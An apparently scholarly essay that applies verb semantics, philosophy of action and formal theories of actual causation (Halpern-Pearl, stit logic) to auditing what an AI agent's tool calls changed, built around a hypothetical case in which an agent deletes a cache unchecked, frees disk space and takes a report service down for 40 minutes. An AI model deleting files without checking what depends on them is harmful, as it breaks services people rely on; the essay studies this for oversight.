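Linguists designed these levels for verbs, and applying them to an AI agent's tool calls is the author's own extension. *Affectedness*, by Arsenijević, Kratochvíl and Sio, already lists one of the verbs, "delete", with "eat" and "devour" among verbs whose object ceases to exist.

| Level | Tool call | What follows if the agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| A specific final state | Deleting a file | The file is gone from where it was |
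| Some change | Resizing an image | The image has different dimensions, but the verb doesn't say which |
| A possible change | Sending a request to a server | The server may have changed something, or only sent back a page |
| No change implied | Reading a file | Nothing about the file's contents |

In the disk case, the agent set a permission on a file that already had that permission. The command names a specific final state, so it seems to belong at the top level. But the top level also requires a transition into that state, and a command to set a permission normally succeeds whether or not there is anything to change. In this respect "set" is unlike "open", since nobody can open a door that is already open. Setting a permission therefore belongs at the third level. The file ended up with the right permission, but the agent didn't change the permission. (The call may have updated a timestamp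 that the system keeps for the file.)

Other commands can also succeed without changing anything. A program may accept an instruction to make an image 800 pixels wide when the image is already that width. Even the Unix delete command `rm -f` exits successfully when the file it is supposed to remove doesn't exist, so an agent can run it without error and delete nothing.

When a call fails outright, the trace still contains the command. A line that begins with "delete" is therefore closer to the Korean sentence than to the English one, because it shows what the command would have done if it had worked. Someone who reads only the commands and not the responses will overcount the changes. But an error doesn't always mean that nothing changed. If a request to a server times out, the server may have carried it out before the connection failed.

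Many systems can record when a file was last read, so reading a file may change its stored access time. Whether that changes the file depends on whether timestamps count as part of its state. Either way, the word "read" doesn't imply that the access time changed, because the agent would still have read the file if the system hadn't recorded access times.

An agent can also change an object and then change it back. For example, it might make a protected file writable, copy something from it and then restore the protection. Each successful permission call would change the file's permissions, but comparing them before and after the session would show no difference.

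An auditor can therefore infer a change to the object from a command's name only if the name belongs to one of the top two levels and the command did what its name describes. A success code doesn't always establish the second condition. Of the agent's calls in the disk case, only the deletion of the cache meets both conditions. To know whether setting the permission changed anything, the auditor has to know what the permission was before.

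The agent's summary of its work needs the same check. If it reports that it "cleaned the temporary folder", it may be using "clean" as we do for housework, in which case the folder could be as full as before. Such ambiguity is common. Levin's classification of English verbs puts 784 of 3,024 in more than one class.

A name from the bottom two levels doesn't show that an agent changed nothing, either. A request to a server might delete a database, and "sent a request" would still be a true description of what the agent did.

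## Results, consequences and other states that follow an action

If an agent deletes a database, the loss of the database is what von Wright called the *result* of its action. If the agent sends a request and the server responds by deleting the database, the loss is a *consequence* of sending the request.

### Result and consequence

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright allows two readings of "result". The result of opening a window can be the change from closed to open, or the end state of the window being open. On either reading, nobody has opened a window unless it ends up open, at least for a moment. The consequences depend on circumstances, since opening a window may cool the room, but on a hot day the room gets warmer.

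In the disk case, the result of deleting the cache is that the cache is gone, and the extra 26 GB of free space is a consequence. An agent could delete the cache without freeing any space. On Unix systems, if one program deletes a file that another program still has open, the file's name disappears at once, but its space stays occupied until the other program closes it.

If we say instead that the agent freed 26 GB, the free space is the result, because the agent can't have freed 26 GB unless 26 GB more are free. Von Wright says that the line between result and consequence is logically sharp but relative. Someone who opened a window can truthfully say that he cooled the room, and then the lower temperature is the result of cooling the room. Whether the free space is a result or a consequence likewise depends on which action we mean.

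Von Wright adds that whether a state is the result or a consequence of an action depends on the agent's intention, and on other circumstances that he doesn't discuss. This is awkward for an auditor, who usually knows which command the agent ran long before knowing why. But once we have chosen a description of the action, we can separate its result from its consequences without knowing anything about the agent's purposes.

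### Stretching a description

The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed that we can stretch a description of an action to include its consequences or squeeze it to leave them out, and he called this the *accordion effect*. If a man opens a door and startles someone, who then dies of a heart attack, we can say that the man opened the door, that he startled someone, or that he killed someone.

Feinberg thought that this works only where the language has a suitable verb, such as "kill" for causing death. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, reviews the problems with this condition. John Atwell pointed out that a driver can run a stop light and cause an accident, but we have no verb "to accident". Michael Bratman added that even when a verb exists, it may not fit, since causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Davidson's version, that "an agent causes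 what his actions cause", has no such restriction.

Bratman found it artificial that Feinberg's account depends on vocabulary. Fockner traces this dependence to Feinberg's aim. H. L. A. Hart had claimed that sentences about actions serve mainly to ascribe responsibility, and Feinberg wanted to show that a sentence like "he killed him" contains an implicit causal claim. In "he caused his death", that claim is already explicit. On this reading, Feinberg and Davidson describe the same effect in opposite directions.

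If someone complains that the agent took down the reports, an auditor has to narrow that description to a command and what it changed. An auditor who starts from the trace has to widen the description to include later effects, and Bratman's example about the finger shows how this can go wrong. Even if a colleague installed new software only because the agent had made room for it, the agent didn't install the software.

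Davidson also restricts the effect to agents. In *Agency* (1971), he imagines that Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window. Jones broke the window, but we don't say that the bat did, although its movement caused the breakage. We do say that the ball broke it, but according to Davidson this is only shorthand for saying that the ball's motion did. Someone who doubts that software can act in the full sense can still list everything that its tool calls caused, but on Davidson's view "the program took down the reports" would then be the same kind of shorthand.

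### One action or several

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson wrote that someone who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler has done one thing, which can be described in four ways.

Davidson gave his main argument for this in *Agency*. A queen moves her hand so that poison pours into the king's ear, and the king dies. If killing him is a second action, it must be related to the movement of her hand. The movement can't be its cause, because then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king. Besides, once she has poured the poison, there is nothing left for her to do. The killing also can't be a longer event that begins with the movement and ends with the death, because in moving her hand she was already doing something that caused his death, and doing something that causes a death is killing. So the killing is the movement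 of her hand, described by what it led to. Davidson concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies ..."

If the poison takes two days to work, it follows that the queen finished killing the king two days before he died. Davidson's defenders can reply that the movement of her hand can be described as a killing only after he dies, just as a photograph can later become the last one taken of someone. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it still sounds wrong to most people.

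Alvin Goldman holds that the man at the switch performed four actions. In *Action and crime*, he rejects the thesis, which he finds in Michael Moore's work on criminal law, that every complex act is identical to a basic one. The usual argument against this thesis starts from Leibniz's law, which says that identical things share all their properties. Suppose Ned's piano playing sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. We would say that his playing the piano woke Molly, but not that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. If that is a real difference, the two acts are distinct. Those who side with Davidson can reply, following Grice, that the second statement is odd but true.

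*Act individuation and basic acts* puts the opposite challenge. If the acts are distinct, what connects them? Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but it doesn't cause the person's turning on of the light. Goldman's answer, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), is that one act *generates* another, and he distinguishes four ways in which this happens:

1. **Causal.** Flipping the switch generates turning on the light, because it makes the light go on.
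2. **Conventional.** Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling a turn, because there is a rule that it counts as a signal.
3. **Simple.** Jumping six feet generates outjumping George, because George jumped less.
4. **Augmentation.** Running generates running fast, because the runner was fast.

Von Wright also treats two acts as distinct when one produces the result of the other. In *Good and Action*, he says that cooling a room would differ from opening a window even if there were no other way to cool it, because the result of cooling the room is a consequence of the result of opening the window. The person's movements are the same in both acts. *Actions and Events* (1975) takes a middle position, treating acts as distinct if they are related by causal generation but not if they are related in the other three ways.

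All sides can agree on what changed, so an auditor can list the same changes whichever view is right. Davidson distinguishes a person's closing a door from the door's closing, and the light going on is a different event from the prowler becoming alert. The dispute matters when someone counts actions, dates them or asks whether the agent had permission for them.

Suppose that, in the disk case, the agent had permission to free space but not to interrupt the reports. If Davidson is right, the log should contain one action at 02:00, so nobody can count one bad command as five offences. But that action was permitted under one description and forbidden under another, so the auditor has to record permission separately for each description. "Interrupting the reports" would also be logged at 02:00, although the interruption lasted 40 minutes.

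On Goldman's view, the log can have separate entries for deleting the cache, freeing the space and interrupting the reports. Each has its own permission, and links show which acts the agent did by doing others. But this view sets no limit on the number of entries. Deleting the cache, deleting it quickly and deleting it at night would be three acts, and the number of violations would depend on how many descriptions someone had thought of. The middle position suits a log best, because it gives an act its own entry only when the act comes with a further change in the system.

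The choice of description also affects how useful the list of consequences is. *Consequences and Privileged Act Descriptions* (1985) argues that we ascribe a consequence to an action only under a description of the action that can explain the consequence. We would not ordinarily say that Mary became a widow as a consequence of John tensing his finger, because this leaves out that he fired a gun at her husband. The shorter statement may be unhelpful rather than false. Either way, a log that reads "ran a shell command; reports stopped" omits the fact that the reader needs, that the command removed a cache the reports depended on.

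### Changes of relation

Mary's widowhood is a puzzling kind of effect. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim discussed the best-known case. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, however far away she was and whether or not anyone had told her. Nothing travelled from the prison to her, and no law of nature linked the two events, since a widow is just a woman whose husband has died. Kim concluded that her becoming a widow depended on his death but was not caused by it.

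In the disk case, deleting the cache may have made another folder the largest on the server, though nothing inside that folder changed. On Goldman's scheme this would be a case of simple generation, like outjumping George. The new ranking is not the result of deleting the cache in von Wright's sense, since one can delete a cache without making another folder the largest. It isn't a consequence in his sense either, because a consequence has to be caused, and the new ranking follows by arithmetic from the folder sizes.

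We might count the new ranking as an effect because it would not have come about without the deletion and because it can matter. For example, a maintenance script that compresses the largest folder will now compress a different one. But the script has to measure the folders first, and the measurement differs because the cache is gone, so we can trace the sequence from the deletion to the compression without treating "being the largest" as a separate link. There are also too many such changes to list, because a deletion alters the rank or the share of the disk of almost everything that remains.

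The argument against seems stronger. A change of relation is worth noting if a person or program is likely to act on it, but an auditor should not record it as something that happened to the folder.

### Keeping, preventing and omitting

*Two Concepts of Causation* (Ned Hall, 2004) distinguished production from dependence, and Bianchi's reply to Ruben relied on that distinction. In the other doubtful cases, too, an outcome can depend on someone who does not produce it. Whether someone holds a door open against a spring or lets it close, where the door ends up depends on that person, but holding it open takes a constant push and letting it close need not involve doing anything.

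Von Wright classifies these cases by asking what would have happened without any action. He writes $pT{\sim}p$ when a state $p$ ends and $pTp$ when it continues, and he puts $d$ in front for doing and $f$ for forbearing. If $p$ means that a file exists, there are eight possibilities.

| If nobody acted, the file | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| would disappear | Keeping it, $d(pTp)$ | Letting it disappear, $f(pTp)$ |
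| would remain | Destroying it, $d(pT{\sim}p)$ | Letting it remain, $f(pT{\sim}p)$ |
| would stay absent | Producing it, $d({\sim}pTp)$ | Leaving it absent, $f({\sim}pTp)$ |
| would appear | Suppressing it, $d({\sim}pT{\sim}p)$ | Letting it appear, $f({\sim}pT{\sim}p)$ |

Von Wright can treat all eight kinds alike because he uses "change" to include not changing. Someone who doesn't accept that usage will want a separate argument for each.

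**Keeping a state as it is.** It seems right to count a state that an agent maintains as an effect of its action, provided there is evidence that the state would otherwise have ended. Hyman's definition of action leaves such cases out because nothing is different afterwards. But suppose the agent had deleted the cache while another of its own programs still had the file open. That program would have kept the free space at 5 GB, and an auditor who looked only for changes in free space would have missed this, the most important fact of the night. The free space between 02:00 and 03:00 doesn't qualify, because nothing was about to fill it and so the agent wasn't keeping it free. It was a lasting consequence of the deletion.

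The condition about what would happen without action has a weakness, because its answer depends on which two times we compare. In von Wright's terms, an agent can destroy only what would not vanish "of itself" between two occasions, and "of itself" covers the working of a mechanism such as a spring. A scheduled job seems similar. Suppose the agent had deleted the old logs at 02:29, a minute before the job was due to delete them. It would have destroyed them if we compare 02:28 with 02:29, but not if we compare 02:00 with 03:00, since the job would have deleted them by then anyway.

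**Preventing a change.** People often act only to prevent something. In the disk case, the agent's whole task was to stop the backup from running out of room, and if it had succeeded, it would be strange to leave that out of its action's effects. But a prevented event has no time or place and leaves no trace of its own. Deleting the cache also ruled out endless possible events, such as someone copying, renaming or corrupting it the next day. Von Wright's condition helps because it requires that the event would otherwise have happened. As far as anyone knows, nobody was going to corrupt the cache, so the agent didn't prevent that.

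He applies a similar condition to people. In *Of Human Freedom* (1984), he says that an obstacle prevents someone from acting only if that person would otherwise have acted. If an agent locks a folder that nobody wants to open, it makes the folder impossible to open but doesn't prevent anyone from opening it.

**Omitting.** In von Wright's basic definition, an agent forbears to do something if it can do it and doesn't. He also describes stronger kinds, in which the agent knows that it could act, decides not to, or decides not to despite being tempted. The consequences of a forbearance are whatever the action would have prevented, and he sees no difference in principle between these and the consequences of acts.

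The effect of an omission is the difference that the omitted action would have made, as one of von Wright's cases shows. A man can carry one of two wounded people to safety but has no time to go back for the other. If he leaves both and they die, von Wright holds him responsible, strictly speaking, for only one death, because he could have saved only one of them.

One objection to counting omissions is that they don't produce anything, since someone who does nothing doesn't push, cut or move anything. Another is that there are too many of them. An agent that can run shell commands could rename or delete any file it has permission to change. On the basic definition, it forbears to do nearly all of these things at every moment, and no log could list them all.

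Both objections have some force, but they don't show that omissions never matter. If a nurse doesn't give a patient his medicine, we want that in the record even though she produced nothing. We can limit how many omissions we record by including only failures to do things that the task called for or that the agent is known to have considered. In the disk case, the agent didn't check which programs used the cache. If it had the means to check, this omission is worth recording. The 40 minutes without reports are a consequence of that omission only if checking would have led the agent to delete something else.

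Von Wright also uses "omit" only for things the agent was able to do. If the agent had no way of sending messages, it didn't omit to warn the people who needed the reports. If its session had ended before the colleague installed the software, it didn't omit to protect the space.

Opportunities can also disappear. Until 02:30 the agent was forbearing to delete the old logs, provided that it could have deleted them. Then the scheduled job deleted them, and at that point the agent could at most have forborne to save them.

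Von Wright also counts an unsuccessful attempt as a forbearance if the action was within the agent's ability. He says we are free to define the word differently, and an auditor should do so to distinguish an agent that tried to warn someone and failed from one that never tried.

### Describing an entry in a record

An auditor should state the narrowest result first and list the consequences separately. To find the narrowest result, we look for the description that would still be true if nothing further had followed. "It freed 26 GB" fails this test, since the agent could have deleted the cache while another program kept it open. "It removed the cache" passes. For the deletion at 02:00, the entry might look like this:

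| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Call | Command at 02:00 to delete the cache; no error |
| Narrowest result | The cache is no longer in its folder |
| Consequences | Free space rose from 5 GB to 31 GB; the report service failed for 40 minutes |
| Changes of relation | Another folder may now be the largest |
| Kept or prevented | Nothing known |
| Omitted | No check on which programs used the cache |

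An entry is more useful if it stops at the first change in the thing that the call names. A narrower entry could stop at the text the language model puts out, which is the nearest equivalent to the bodily movements where Davidson stopped, but it would leave out the cache.

Each consequence also needs its own evidence. If the report service turns out to have failed because of a network fault, the auditor can delete that item and leave the rest of the entry. If the entry had said only that the agent "took down the reports", the auditor would have to withdraw the whole entry, and the record would no longer show that the agent deleted anything.

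## When an action is the cause of a state

Before listing the report service's failure as a consequence of deleting the cache, an auditor needs a way to tell whether the deletion caused it. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If the agent had left the cache alone, the service would presumably have kept running, so the deletion passes this *but-for test*.

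The question is about one night on one server, not about what generally makes report services fail. Halpern (2015) calls causation in a specific case like this *actual causality* in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

The agent's deletion was not a but-for cause of the backup's failure. Without the agent, the scheduled job would have freed 8 GB, raising free space from 5 GB to only 13 GB. That is below the 30 GB target, so the backup would presumably have failed anyway. The colleague's installation was a but-for cause, because 39 GB would have been free without it.

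### Where the but-for test fails

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although almost everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

The test also fails when two sufficient causes coincide, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree. Either alone would have burned the forest down without the other, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

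Whether the disk case involves overdetermination depends on which state we ask about. At 03:00 the server had 39 GB free. It would have had 13 GB without the agent's deletion, 31 GB without the scheduled job's, and 5 GB without either.

| State at 03:00 | Without the agent's deletion | Without the job's deletion | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 35 GB free | No | No | Both deletions |
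| At least 30 GB free | No | Yes | The agent's deletion |
| At least 10 GB free | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Halpern makes the same point with two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river. Which of the companies killed the fish depends on whether the lethal amount is 120 kg, 80 kg or 50 kg.

### Structural causal models

Suppose the server also has a cleaner, a program that checks for the cache at 03:00 and deletes it if it is still there. The agent deletes the cache at 02:00, so the cleaner finds nothing to delete. At 04:00 the cache is gone. The cleaner is in Billy's position, since it would have produced the same outcome an hour later.

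A *structural causal model* describes a situation like this with variables and equations. Three variables are enough here, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. $A$ is whether the agent deletes the cache at 02:00, $C$ is whether the cleaner deletes it at 03:00, and $E$ is whether the cache is gone at 04:00.

$$C = \neg A \qquad\qquad E = A \lor C$$

The cleaner deletes the cache only if the agent hasn't, and the cache is gone if either of them has deleted it. Factors outside the model, called *exogenous* variables, determine whether the agent deletes the cache. The agent's instructions are one example. A *context* gives each exogenous variable a value, and if the equations aren't circular, it determines the value of every other variable. Here the agent deletes the cache ($A = 1$), so the cleaner doesn't ($C = 0$) and the cache is gone ($E = 1$).

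The equations work in only one direction. The first implies that stopping the agent would make the cleaner run, but not that switching off the cleaner would make the agent delete the cache. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate the variables that depend on it, which is called an *intervention*. If we set $A$ to 0, $C$ becomes 1 and $E$ stays at 1, so $E$ does not depend on $A$ under the but-for test.

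Saying what would have happened requires more knowledge than making predictions does. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Correlations are enough to predict what we will observe. To predict the effect of an intervention, we have to know which variables influence which. To say what would have happened on a particular occasion, we need to know the underlying deterministic relationships. An auditor can find these for the cleaner by reading its script, but this is harder when the other program belongs to a company that doesn't publish its code.

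### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed running the but-for test while holding certain other facts fixed. Their first definition appeared in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler than both. Let $M$ be the model and $u$ the context, and let $[X \leftarrow x']$ stand for the intervention that sets $X$ to $x'$. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

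1. **Both happened.** $(M,u) \models (X = x) \land \varphi$. A deletion that never took place can't have caused anything.
2. **The outcome depends on $X$ once we hold some actual facts fixed.** There is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ for $X$, such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$. The set $W$ can be empty, and then this is just the but-for test.
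3. **Nothing in the cause is superfluous.** $X$ can stand for several variables at once, but no smaller selection of them may meet the first two conditions. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would count as a cause too.

In the cleaner variant, the second condition allows us to hold $C$ at 0, because the cleaner did not in fact delete anything.

| | $A$ | $C$ | $E$ |
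|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves the cache alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent leaves the cache alone, with $C$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the cache is still there at 04:00, so the agent's deletion is an actual cause of the cache being gone. The cleaner being switched on is not an actual cause, because once the agent has deleted the cache, switching off the cleaner makes no difference, whatever else we hold fixed.

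Whether an action counts as a cause can depend on whether the values we hold fixed are the actual ones. Suppose a prisoner will die if one guard loads a second guard's gun and the second guard fires it, or if a third guard loads and fires his own. The first guard loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition allowed us to imagine that the second guard fired and the third didn't, so it counted the first guard's loading as a cause of death. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because neither of those things happened.

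Under the modified definition, the match and the lightning together are a cause of the forest fire and each is *part* of a cause, whereas under the two earlier definitions each is a cause. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in his sense. An auditor should therefore list the parts of causes too. For example, the two deletions together caused at least 10 GB to be free at 03:00, so a list of only individual causes would be empty.

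Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, defend holding some facts fixed as a way to follow one causal path at a time, though they admit that it seems ad hoc at first. A loan applicant's gender may affect the lender's decision through salary, and also through how reliable the lender thinks men or women are. To isolate the path through salary, we hold the perception of reliability fixed and vary gender. In the cleaner variant, the agent's deletion affects the cache directly, and also indirectly by leaving the cleaner with nothing to do. Holding $C$ fixed isolates the direct path.

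Halpern and Pass also restate the definition without equations. Roughly, a cause is something that passes the but-for test given some fact that actually held, such as the fact that the cleaner deleted nothing. This version can handle causal claims about people's beliefs, which the original can't.

Researchers have applied the Halpern-Pearl definition to blame, databases and program verification, according to *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025). Hammond and colleagues mention definitions of intent that use closely related models. But finding every cause takes a lot of computation. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe their method as the first guaranteed to find all the actual causes of an outcome and nothing else. In their tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables.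 An agent's session may contain hundreds of tool calls, so an auditor has to choose a few to model.

### Seeing to it that

Nuel Belnap, John Horty and other logicians connect agents to outcomes differently, using their *stit* logic (short for "sees to it that"), which represents the future as a branching tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes how it works. Each complete path through the tree is a *history*. At a given moment, an agent's options divide the histories that are still possible into groups called *choice cells*. The agent can choose a cell, but usually not which history within it comes about.

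Let $H_m$ be the set of all histories through moment $m$, and let $\llbracket\varphi\rrbracket_m$ be the set of those on which $\varphi$ is true. On the *deliberative* version of the logic, agent $i$ sees to it that $\varphi$ on a history $h$ if and only if

$$\text{Choice}_i^m(h) \subseteq \llbracket\varphi\rrbracket_m \quad\text{and}\quad \llbracket\varphi\rrbracket_m \neq H_m.$$

The first half requires the agent's choice to guarantee the outcome, and the second requires that the outcome was not already settled. A weaker version, named after Brian Chellas, includes only the first half. It implies that everyone sees to it that two and two make four, since this is true whatever anyone chooses.

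In the cleaner variant, the agent can delete the cache at 02:00 or leave it alone. Assuming that nobody restores it, the cache is gone at 04:00 on every history, because the cleaner deletes it if the agent doesn't. Under the deliberative version, the agent did not see to it that the cache would be gone at 04:00, because that outcome was already settled. But the agent did see to it that the cache would be gone at 02:30, because the cleaner wouldn't have deleted it by then.

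This is consistent with the verdict that the deletion was an actual cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition concerns how the outcome came about, given everything else that happened, so it is the one needed to explain why the folder is empty. Stit logic is more useful for determining whether the agent could have saved the cache by leaving it alone, because it concerns whether the agent's choice settled something that was still open.

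These questions can also have different answers when several people are involved. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance imagine two killers who each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves it, but if she hadn't, one of the killers would have served it a moment later. A guard could have stepped in but didn't. For each person, Karimian and colleagues ask whether something the person did contributed to the attempted murder, and whether the person could have prevented it, given what the others would have done.

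| | Contributed | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No |
| The guard | No | Yes |

The waiter is in the same position as the agent in the cleaner variant. The guard's case shows that theories of actual causation also differ from one another. Karimian and colleagues don't count doing nothing as a cause, but on Halpern's definition, the guard's not stepping in is a but-for cause of the attempt if the model has a variable for whether he steps in.

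Several authors think stit logic needs additions to handle causation. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, says stit logic runs into difficulties when agents don't act independently of one another. She adds a but-for test and the NESS test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. In the forest fire, the match passes the NESS test because it was enough to start a fire without the lightning. Streit, in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, says stit logics allow some reasoning about what would have happened but can't fully express the causal reasoning that structural models can.

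### The choice of variables

A common objection to the Halpern-Pearl definition is that its results depend on which variables we choose. The philosopher Ned Hall imagined an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Flipping the switch doesn't seem to have caused the train to arrive.

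Halpern shows that the definition gives the same answer, that the flip isn't a cause, if one variable records which track the train took. But Hall's model has two variables, one for whether the train took the left track and one for whether it took the right. We can then hold fixed that the train didn't take the left track, and imagine that the engineer didn't flip the switch. The train would take neither track and wouldn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause. The variable for the right-hand track just repeats whether the engineer flipped the switch, and if we leave it out, the equations are the same as those of the cleaner variant.

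We can also reverse the verdict about the cleaner by replacing $C$ with a variable $R$ for which program removed the cache. $R$ is "agent" if $A = 1$ and "cleaner" if $A = 0$. If we set $A$ to 0 and let $R$ change, the cleaner removes the cache. If we set $A$ to 0 but hold $R$ at "agent", the cache is gone by definition. The cache is gone at 04:00 in both cases, so the agent's deletion is no longer an actual cause, although we have changed only our description of the events.

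Halpern replies that the variables in a model express what we care about. For the forest fire, he shows that if we add a variable for whether the match started the fire without any lightning, the lightning is the only cause and the match isn't part of any cause. He regards this as a feature of the definition.

This reply is too permissive for an audit, because a lawyer for the arsonist could add the same variable. A better rule is to give two things separate variables if one could fail while the other worked. The agent and the cleaner are separate programs and either could crash without the other, so each should have its own variable. A train at a working junction has to take one track or the other, so one variable is enough. By the same rule, nobody should add the variable about the match without evidence that the lightning started the fire first. The rule leaves some room for judgment,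 but an auditor can defend a choice of variables by pointing to how the system works.

### What counts as normal

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and added a theory of what is normal. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, we may use an imagined situation in the second condition only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. This handles Hall's train, because a train that doesn't go left when the switch is set to the left is less normal than one that arrives.

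Halpern's account also handles a puzzle about an antidote. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin who wants to make the bodyguard look good then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote saved the victim. But without the antidote, nobody would have poisoned the coffee. To count the antidote as a cause of survival, we have to imagine the assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote, which contradicts his motives. Halpern excludes this situation as abnormal, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

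However, the same rule seems to give the wrong answer about the cleaner. To count the agent's deletion as a cause, we had to imagine that the cleaner left alone a cache it was supposed to delete, which is less normal than what happened. If we exclude that scenario, neither the agent's deletion nor anything the cleaner did is an actual cause of the cache's being gone, even though the trace contains the command that removed it.

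Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, finds a similar problem in the work of Andreas and Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation. They wanted to distinguish cases like the railway switch from cases where one process cuts off another that would have had the same outcome. At first they used only the structure of the equations, but later they appealed to which events are *deviant*, meaning departures from a default. Beckers argues that their later definitions give the wrong result whenever the backup process isn't deviant, such as a cleaner that runs every night.

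Beckers also proves that their newest definition is equivalent to one of their earlier ones, which they had presented as a rival kind of theory. The earlier definition is based on whether the cause belonged to a set of actual conditions that was minimally sufficient for the outcome. He then constructs a third definition, based on what would have happened without the cause, and shows that it always agrees with the other two. So we can't predict a theory's verdicts from whether its defenders describe it as being about laws or about what would have happened otherwise.

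For an audit, it seems best to decide what caused an outcome without using normality, and to use normality afterwards to choose which causes to mention first. This also helps keep causation separate from permission, as auditors usually want. People often call something abnormal because it breaks a rule, so if an auditor used normality to identify causes, whether the agent caused an outcome could depend on whether it had permission to act.

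### Chance

In a structural causal model, the context determines the value of every other variable. If the cleaner works on nine nights out of ten, a modeller can represent the chance with an exogenous variable whose value settles whether the cleaner would have worked on a particular night. This is reasonable for most software, because jobs usually fail for a reason, such as a lack of memory. It is less reasonable if nothing about the night settles what would have happened. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition in a probabilistic setting and cites work by Beckers that extends the study of actual causation to models whose equations don't fix a single outcome.

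Stit logic represents an open future from the start, but very unlikely possibilities can change its verdicts. If the cleaner crashes and the cache survives in even one possible history, the outcome wasn't settled at 02:00, and the agent did see to it that the cache would be gone at 04:00. But if in even one history the agent deletes the cache and someone restores it before 04:00, the deletion didn't guarantee the outcome, and the agent didn't see to it. In the original disk case, the colleague could have installed the software early, so the agent didn't see to it that 30 GB would be free at 03:00, even though it was free and wouldn't have been without the agent.

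Huffer (2007), in *Actions and outcomes*, finds results like this counterintuitive. Her alternative requires only that the outcome occur and depend on what the agent did, not that it occur on every history the agent's choice leaves open. This gives a better answer about the 30 GB. But if the cleaner is certain to work, whether the cache is gone at 04:00 doesn't depend on what the agent did, so requiring the simplest form of dependence brings back the problem with the but-for test.

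Streit adds probabilities to stit logic, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Streit gives two definitions of responsibility, based on different background assumptions, and finds counterexamples to each of the non-probabilistic proposals under discussion. Streit concludes that we can't use such counterexamples to decide which proposal to prefer. Halpern likewise knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition, including his own, is the right one, and thinks the most we can do is show that a definition is useful.

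At least in the cleaner variant, Halpern's definition counts the agent's deletion as a cause whether or not the cleaner would have worked. If the cleaner would have worked, the deletion is an actual cause because we can hold $C$ at 0. If it would have failed, the deletion is a but-for cause. So an auditor who learns a week later that the cleaner had crashed at midnight doesn't have to change the finding that the agent's deletion caused the cache to be gone at 04:00.

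## Measuring an agent's effects against what would have happened anyway

The tests for actual causation give a yes-or-no answer about one outcome at a time. AI safety researchers wanted a number because they were training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If side effects reduce its reward, the agent should learn to avoid them, and nobody has to list every possible side effect, such as a broken vase, in advance. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and used small simulated worlds, but anyone measuring how much a language-model agent changed still has to choose a baseline.

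The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues subtract from the reward depends on the choice of baseline and on how the distance between that baseline and the actual state is measured. Each choice can cause different problems.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, meaning how things were when the agent began. In the disk case, the server had 5 GB free at 01:00 and 39 GB at 03:00, so on this baseline the agent gets credit for 34 GB, including the 8 GB that the scheduled job freed.

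The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The job would still have deleted the old logs, leaving 13 GB free at 03:00. The difference is 26 GB, the size of the cache.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, after everything the agent has already done. At 02:00 the baseline compares 31 GB with 5 GB, so it again attributes 26 GB to the agent. At 02:30 the agent does nothing, so both sides of the comparison include the job's deletion and the difference is zero.

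The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines give the same total here, but they differ in how often they penalize the agent. It incurs a penalty for the 26 GB only once on the stepwise baseline, but on the inaction baseline it incurs one at 02:00 and again at every later step while the difference lasts. The totals would differ if the agent had put the cache back at 02:45. The inaction baseline would then show no difference at 03:00, but the stepwise baseline would have recorded two changes of 26 GB.

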